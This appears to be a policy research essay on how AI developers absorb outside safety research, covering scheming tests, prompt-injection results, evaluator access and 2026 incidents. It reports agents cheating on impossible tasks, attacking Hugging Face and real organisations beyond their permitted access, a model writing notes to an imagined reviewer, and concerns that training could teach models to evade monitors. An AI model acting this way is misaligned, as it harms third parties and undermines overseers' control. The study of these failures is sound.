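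Even a low rate of lying on MASK would be limited evidence of safety. The scenarios mostly test whether a model will deceive someone when its instructions encourage it to, whereas the greater worry is a model that deceives its developer for reasons of its own. The LessWrong post goes a little too far in arguing that the test has almost nothing to do with catastrophic misalignment, since a model that lies readily is harder to supervise.

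### Apollo Research and OpenAI

*Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), a joint study by OpenAI and Apollo Research, examined scheming, in which a model secretly pursues goals that its developer did not intend. Apollo, a British organisation that tests AI models for deception, contributed tests that gave models opportunities to act covertly, for example by withholding information. OpenAI contributed deliberative alignment, its method for training a model to reason about written rules before it acts.

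In a joint project between OpenAI and Apollo Research, training reduced the rate of covert actions in OpenAI's o3 model from 13% to 0.4%. The trained models also recognised more often that they were being tested, which contributed to the improvement, so their behaviour outside tests may have improved less. Apollo could not have trained o3 itself, and OpenAI gained from tests written by specialists in scheming. But the trained models were experimental versions, so the results do not show that the models people use have changed.

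A footnote in the *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* (2025) cites the work, which shows only that Anthropic's staff knew of it within weeks.

### What the adopters added

| Method | Origin | Adopter | Form of transfer | In-house additions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct preference optimisation | Stanford | Meta, DeepSeek, Alibaba | Paper | Preference data; Meta also changed the loss |
| Sparse autoencoders | Academic researchers and Anthropic | Google DeepMind, which later gave them lower priority | Papers | Software, an improved version and practical tests |
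| Inoculation prompting | Two research groups, one including Anthropic staff | Anthropic, at least in trials | Joint project and paper | A version for reinforcement learning |
| MASK | Center for AI Safety and Scale AI | xAI | Paper and public test questions | A threshold, modified questions and new grading |
| Tests for scheming | Apollo Research | OpenAI, in a joint study | Joint project | Model access and training |
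| Deliberative alignment | OpenAI | xAI, in a similar form | Paper | Its own refusal policy and examples |
| Petri, a tool for automated audits | Anthropic | xAI | Published tool | Its own scenarios |

The last two methods came to xAI from competitors. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) describes training the model on examples that reason about its refusal policy, which is "similar in spirit" to OpenAI's method, and an audit built on Anthropic's tool. The safety methods that developers publish therefore become outside research for their competitors, much like the knowledge that leaks from competitors in Cohen and Levinthal's model.

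Grok 4.20 shows that a developer can adopt a sensible method and get mixed results. In ordinary chat, the share of harmful requests that the model answered fell from 5–7% for Grok 4.1 to almost zero. On AgentHarm, an outside test that gives a model tools and malicious tasks, the share rose from 4–14% to 30%. On AgentDojo, which hides hostile instructions in the material a model reads, the success rate of attacks rose from 1–5% to 33%. The April card does not show the earlier figures beside the new ones. Many other things changed between the two models, and xAI may have run the tests differently, so the new refusal training may not have caused these increases, but it evidently did not protect the model in these settings.

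Borrowed tests can also give too favourable a picture. On Anthropic's test for sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users who are wrong, Grok 4.20 changed its answer 3–4% of the time, compared with 7% for Grok 4. On a test xAI built from its own users' conversations, the rate was 35–38%, compared with 36% for Grok 4. A developer with no test of its own would have reported a clear improvement. xAI also suggests that better instruction-following may explain Grok 4.20's lower rate of lying, but reports that the same change made the model more vulnerable to system prompts that encourage misuse, with violations rising from 16% for Grok 4 to 32%.

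Large safety teams also make mistakes when applying outside research. Many researchers advise developers not to reward or punish a model's written reasoning, because the model may learn to hide what it is thinking. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* describes several occasions on which Anthropic did this by accident. In one, a technical error exposed about 8% of the reasoning to the reward calculation while Anthropic was training Claude Mythos. The error also affected two other models before anyone noticed. Anthropic's staff understood the advice but lacked a reliable check that the training code followed it.

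The larger teams seem to have more capacity to find out why something went wrong. When tests revealed several kinds of misbehaviour in Claude 4, Anthropic's researchers did not know at first what was causing it, or which remedies would work beyond the cases they had caught. They then revised the safety training over several generations of models. An outside paper could suggest remedies, but finding the cause required access to the training data.

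### Chinese and open-weight developers

Chinese developers use outside research. DeepSeek and Alibaba adopted direct preference optimisation early, and DeepSeek's 2025 article in *Nature* on its R1 model reports results on outside safety tests such as HarmBench. There is much less public evidence of how they manage severe risks. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve developers that have published a policy on the subject. The list includes Naver of South Korea and G42 of the United Arab Emirates, but no company from mainland China.

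Developers that release their models' weights, as DeepSeek, Alibaba and Meta have done, can also use fewer outside methods, because they cannot make other people run a filter or a monitor on a downloaded model. A published filter that is valuable to Anthropic may be of little use to DeepSeek, however capable its staff are. Safety training is included in the released weights, though others can remove it by training the model further.

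The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index of December 2025 ranked Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind above xAI, Meta and the Chinese developers it covered, and gave no company more than a C+. This matches the usual impression of which companies have larger safety teams. However, the index relies heavily on public documents and companies' answers to a questionnaire, so a developer that does good work without describing it will score badly.

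### Disclosure

The number of people working on safety at each developer is hard to determine because model cards and safety frameworks do not give comparable staff numbers. Estimates also depend on whether they include only researchers or also engineers who build filters and staff who write policy. Eight people reported Google DeepMind's results on sparse autoencoders, which gives a minimum size for one team. xAI's model cards name no authors, so there is no similar minimum for xAI. With so few developers and no reliable headcounts, nobody can estimate how much an extra safety researcher adds to a developer's use of outside work.

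Developers also differ greatly in how much they publish. The system card for Claude Opus 4.8 has 244 pages, according to thezvi's *Claude Opus 4.8*. The card for Grok 4.20 has eight, and xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025 without one (Nolan, 2025, *Elon Musk released xAI's Grok 4 without any safety reports*). By Grok 4.6 the card had grown to 41 pages, though well over half of them cover the model's capabilities. A longer card mentions more outside methods, so Anthropic would appear to adopt more than xAI even if both used the same ones. It also reveals more mistakes. Redwood Research could criticise the errors in Anthropic's training because Anthropic had reported them.

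*Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card* praises the card's thoroughness but argues that some of its conclusions are too confident, partly because many of the AI graders belong to the same family as the model being tested.

Methods that a developer tried and dropped are the least documented. xAI's 2025 draft framework listed circuit breakers, which interrupt a model's internal processing when it is about to produce something dangerous. xAI did not include them among the safeguards in the final framework and gave no reason there. They may have failed a careful test, or xAI may not have had time to build them. Google DeepMind's account of sparse autoencoders is unusual because it gives both the result and the decision. Even that account appeared only as an informal post, because the team did not think the material suited a paper.

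## Whether AI developers need internal safety teams to use outside research

Google DeepMind gave sparse autoencoders lower priority after its own researchers had tested them on a practical task. A developer without such researchers would have had to take the published results on trust or ignore them. Examples like this suggest a general argument for keeping an internal safety team:

Premise 1: A developer has to judge which outside safety research is sound and useful.

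Premise 2: It has to adapt that research to its own models and systems.

Premise 3: Only people who do such research themselves can judge and adapt it well.

Premise 4: Outsiders cannot fully supply those people.

Conclusion: Outside safety research makes a developer's systems little safer if its internal safety team is weak.

The argument applies Cohen and Levinthal's idea of absorptive capacity to safety. Its first two premises match the two abilities that Arora and Gambardella distinguished, the ability to evaluate outside knowledge and the ability to use it. These premises are hard to deny, but the third and fourth hold only for some kinds of work.

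### Judging outside tests and methods

Running a published test can take more judgement than it seems to. In July 2026 OpenAI ran tens of thousands of AI agents on ExploitGym, a published test of how well models exploit weaknesses in software. About 700 of them went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data sets. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) examines the incident for METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and for Redwood Research. It cites an estimate by the test's designers that 30–40% of the test's targets are impossible to exploit in the intended way. Agents with impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat, began to cooperate, and attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how the scoring worked.

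An engineer can check whether a task is solvable, but it takes some knowledge of alignment research to see that the check matters because an agent given an impossible task may cheat. Once someone has worked this out, others can apply it with little effort. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) sets out rules for organisations that test its unreleased models with reduced safeguards against hacking. They should confirm that each challenge is solvable, verify the network settings before every evaluation, and phrase limits as instructions ("You should not access the internet") rather than as claims about the environment. A developer with no safety researchers could adopt these rules.

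Published code and open models also make outside research easier to judge. Outsiders can try a method on an open model and report that it fails, as Kantamneni and colleagues did with sparse autoencoders. A developer can wait for such results, but it still has to check whether they hold for its own models. Outside research cannot reveal faults that exist only in a developer's own training. In February 2026, for example, Anthropic noticed that a model in training was writing notes to "the reviewer" on tasks that had never mentioned one, and rolled the model back three days to a version that had not learnt the habit.

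### Researchers or engineers

Much of the work of adapting a safety method is ordinary engineering. After its own security incidents in 2026, Anthropic built a classifier that blocks an agent's attempts to break out of a test environment and alerts a person. Competent engineers could probably have built it from a clear description. Anthropic also wanted a similar classifier for its training environments, but its staff had to modify the design so that training would not reward the model for evading the classifier. An engineer unaware of this danger might have installed the original version in both places and made the model harder to supervise. The third premise is therefore true of the classifier for training environments but hardly of the one for test environments.

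Adapting a method can also take continuous work. Anthropic has been developing tools to detect cheating in training since Claude Sonnet 3.7, but by spring 2026 it was producing training environments faster than it could check them. In April it froze changes for about a month and flagged more than 10% of the environments in use. Some staff had also dismissed valid warnings from the automated monitors as false alarms. So even a developer with a large safety team can have the right method but too few people, or too little care, to act on the results.

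### AI systems as a substitute for staff

AI systems, rather than safety staff, might adapt outside methods. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger thezvi reports METR's estimate that Anthropic's capabilities are advancing about twice as fast (range 1.3 to 3 times) as they did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR attributes most of the acceleration to AI systems that do AI research. If these systems can speed up that research, a small safety team with enough computing power might adapt as many outside methods as a large one does now.

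However, progress is easier to measure in capabilities than in safety, where a method can appear to work because it has hidden a problem. The Hugging Face investigation shows how difficult it can be to notice such problems. Wijk and colleagues relied on agents running OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol model to read about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long, and used about US$400,000 of computing credits in six days. The agents wrote well over a thousand pages, made errors that the investigators did not catch for some time, and often adopted the point of view of the agents they were examining. GPT-5.6 Sol had also taken part in the attack, so the investigators could not rule out that it had misled them.

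Wijk and colleagues believe that a reasonable human researcher with similar instructions and enough time would have avoided most of these errors. This is an expert opinion, not a measured comparison, and "enough time" assumes a lot, since they also say the investigation would have been infeasible in six days without AI. The agents did most of the reading, but the investigators still had to decide which findings to believe. A developer with a weak safety team would have the same thousand pages and fewer people able to make those judgments. But people are not always the more reliable check, since Anthropic's automated monitors were sometimes right when its human reviewers were wrong.

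### Outsiders as testers

Outside testers supply skills and test environments that a developer lacks, but dividing the work can leave a fault that neither side notices. Both Anthropic and OpenAI use a company called Irregular to test how well their models can hack. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) describes how Claude models broke into the systems of three real organisations during such tests. The prompts said that the models had no internet access, but they did, because of what Anthropic calls a misunderstanding between itself and Irregular. Neither company knew about the access, and either could have discovered it by checking the network or reading the logs more thoroughly.

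The earliest of these incidents dates from April, but Anthropic began looking only in July, after OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face. Anthropic's staff then went through 141,006 test runs and identified all three incidents by the following day. They had the skill to find the fault but had not applied it to tests that someone else ran, whereas Fiat's development teams lacked the skill they needed.

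Two days after Anthropic informed Irregular, Irregular told OpenAI that one of OpenAI's models had also attacked a real website during a misconfigured test. OpenAI (2026) does not say how Irregular discovered this, but the dates suggest that Anthropic's review prompted it. If so, Anthropic's staff uncovered a contractor's mistake that had affected both Anthropic and its competitor OpenAI.

An outside tester with good monitoring can detect and contain unauthorised agent activity without the developer's help. The UK AI Security Institute began a test on 25 July in which it deliberately gave agents internet access, and some acted outside the test's limits. On 28 July the institute's own security monitoring detected unusual data transfers, and its staff contained the activity within about an hour. They told OpenAI on 3 August. But the institute had not told the agents what they could and could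 not do on the internet, which it identifies as a possible cause.

Outsiders can also find weaknesses that a large internal team has missed. According to METR, one of its staff spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's system for monitoring its agents and discovered several new vulnerabilities. METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher to OpenAI for a similar exercise in July and August. Reuters' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that they found several flaws. Only OpenAI's staff could repair these, and the company says it has fixed those affecting its production safeguards, though the outside researchers have not verified this.

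The Hugging Face investigation depended even more on insiders. OpenAI set the period under investigation and assembled the transcripts, and nine of its researchers answered the investigators' questions. On their first two visits, the investigators relied on about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had selected. On the third, a much larger set led them to revise their account. They could not query the main model involved, and their remit excluded how training had produced the behaviour, which METR considers part of a full investigation. A full investigation could take weeks or months, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. OpenAI also benefited, as its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* acknowledges that the outsiders' assessment informed its own analysis.

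### Embedded evaluators

If outsiders are limited mainly by short visits and restricted access, a developer could give them longer stays and fuller access. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to embed independent evaluators with access comparable to an employee's, and Sam Altman of OpenAI promised the same. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* describes the arrangement with METR that Anthropic announced in October. OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations on 16 November, and thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* quotes the terms.

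| Developer and evaluator | Task | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic and METR | Risks, incidents and safety practices | Six people with access like that of Anthropic's risk assessment teams, but not to customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture | No veto; Anthropic can require narrow redactions, which METR can question publicly |
| Anthropic and SecureBio | The chemical and biological chapter of a risk report | Limited | Needs approval |
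| OpenAI and Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against their developer | Six people for four months, with selected models, data and staff | Two reports; OpenAI can request redactions of confidential material |
| OpenAI and METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Versions of the model from that run, its outputs and monitoring records | Terms not announced in detail |
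| OpenAI and Transluce | Quality and coverage of alignment tests | Six weeks, with selected models and researchers | Nothing on models that OpenAI uses only internally |
| OpenAI and Goodfire | Analysing the insides of models during training | "Deep access", not further defined | Mainly for OpenAI's researchers, with some findings made public |

OpenAI's terms fall short of Altman's promise. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx of the safety group Nightingale says that only two of the four organisations seem able to talk to employees, and that none can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replies that no standards for such work exist yet, that it expects to deepen the arrangements, and that evaluators can ask to speak to more staff. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't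 look independent at all* (2026) reports that OpenAI admits METR's assessment is narrower than METR had proposed.

A developer could lift these limits, so they do not prove that outsiders are unable to do the work. METR's six people at Anthropic may come to know the company's systems as well as new employees would. However, Lee and Allen found that technical recruits took a long time to become integrated, which suggests that a visit of six weeks or even four months may be too short.

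An evaluator that does the work of staff also becomes less independent. Goodfire will help OpenAI debug its training runs, which thezvi compares to contract work. Anthropic is paying the consultancy Accenture for an evaluation by Faculty, Accenture's AI business. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* points out that Anthropic and Accenture already run a joint business group, and that several evaluators have argued against such commercial ties in an open letter. Embedded evaluators can therefore replace some internal staff, but the more they do so, the less reason outsiders have to trust their approval.

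### What management does with the findings

A skilled team makes little difference if nobody with authority acts on what it reports. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) indicates that OpenAI had some warning of the danger. Agents had been using unsanctioned message boards in training since May, and on 26 June they gained administrator access to an internal system that they misused again in July. It is unclear how much of this senior managers knew before the attack, so the cause may have been slow detection rather than a decision to carry on.

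Managers can also weaken the contact between insiders and outsiders. In October OpenAI dismissed three employees for what it called violations of its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believe they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). OpenAI disputes this. Either way, employees who fear for their jobs will tell outside evaluators less. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that California's attorney general has sued OpenAI, alleging that its culture puts growth above safety.

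Anthropic's managers approved the month-long freeze, moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and temporarily paused most new product features. But that effort did not cover the tests that outside partners ran, which is where the July incidents came to light. A strong team with willing managers can therefore still miss problems if neither checks where they occur.

Management is a third activity to consider alongside internal safety work and outside research. An internal team and outside research may be complements only in a company whose managers act on warnings. If so, hiring more safety researchers would do little for a company whose managers fail to act on them, until those managers changed their behaviour.

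### Where the analogy with corporate R&D fails

The studies of corporate R&D measured sales, patents, productivity or drugs in development. The benefit of safety work is the harm it prevents, which is much harder to count. Suppose a strong safety team cuts a developer's yearly chance of a serious accident from 4% to 2%. The chance that six developers would all go five years without a serious accident would be 29% with weak teams and 55% with strong ones. A clean record would therefore be weak evidence that the teams had helped, and estimating how their effect depends on outside research would be even harder.

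Many of the people who benefit from safety work are not the developer's owners or customers. In the Irregular tests, the organisations whose systems Claude entered had no part in the evaluation. A drug company that chooses its licences badly bears most of the loss itself, so its choices are some evidence of what works. A developer that underinvests in safety may be acting in its own interest while others bear the risk. An adoption test would therefore show which combinations are profitable for developers, not which ones make their systems safe. For the same reason, even strong complementarity would not guarantee that developers hire enough safety staff.

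Another difference is that an outside safety evaluation is valuable partly because it is independent, whereas a drug company values a licensed compound for what it does, whoever discovered it. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's argument that its models posed a very low risk of catastrophe by automating R&D, and concluded that Anthropic had not adequately supported it. Anthropic's staff might have found the same gaps, but the public would have less reason to trust their conclusion. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) likewise says that outside assessments help validate its safety claims and protect it against blind spots.

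Even if an internal team were a perfect substitute for outsiders in finding faults, the developer would still need outsiders to make its claims credible. Those outsiders need enough access to check the claims. Apollo Research (2026) warns that without deeper access, governments and outside evaluators may soon be unable to verify claims about loss of control over AI systems. Even when evaluators have close access, readers may not see everything they report. Anthropic redacted the part of METR's report on AI-driven research that dealt with possible bottlenecks.

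### A minimum team or a larger one

The four premises support the claim that a developer needs some safety staff to use outside research, but not the claim that more staff always make that research more valuable. Suppose outside research prevents 1 unit of harm at a developer with no safety staff, 6 units with ten, 7 with fifty and 5 with two hundred, because the largest team has already made some of the same findings. The first ten people make outside research much more useful, but the last 150 make it less useful, even if they prevent much harm themselves. The studies of corporate R&D found both patterns, in the thresholds for contracted research and the falling gains from outside search.

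The best case for a strong internal team is that many problems arise in a developer's own training, and only staff can watch for them every day and change the training when they appear. Outsiders also take up staff time. The Hugging Face investigators repeatedly needed help from researchers who understood how OpenAI had recorded the agents' activity. A developer without such researchers could have handed over the transcripts but explained much less.

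The best argument against needing an internal safety team is that a developer with a weak one may gain the most from outside research, because it has done so little itself. A few engineers can verify that a test environment is sealed or use a published set of harmful requests, and either step could prevent serious harm. The failures of 2026 also occurred at developers with some of the largest safety teams, partly through mistakes that a simple checklist might have caught. This is strong evidence against the claim that outside research is nearly worthless without a strong team, but it doesn't remove the need for staff who can tell when the checklist no longer fits.

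The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) ranks OpenAI first in risk assessment for its broad set of evaluations and varied use of outside testing. xAI, which has adopted several outside tests, fell from fourth place overall to seventh and received a failing grade. These results fit the view that outside tests achieve more alongside strong internal work, but they do not settle the question, because the index gives credit for both and their effects cannot be separated.

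Outside evaluators have also worked mostly with large developers. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a pilot assessment of the risks from AI agents inside companies, covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Developers with weak safety teams and deep outside involvement are about as scarce as Belgian manufacturers that bought technology without doing research, so there is little evidence on how much they would gain.

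The minimum team size probably depends on what the developer builds. A company that adapts someone else's open model for a narrow use may need only an engineer who can run published tests and knows when to seek help. A company that trains new models with reinforcement learning needs people who can recognise cheating, decide whether an outside remedy suits its own training, and persuade managers to stop a run.
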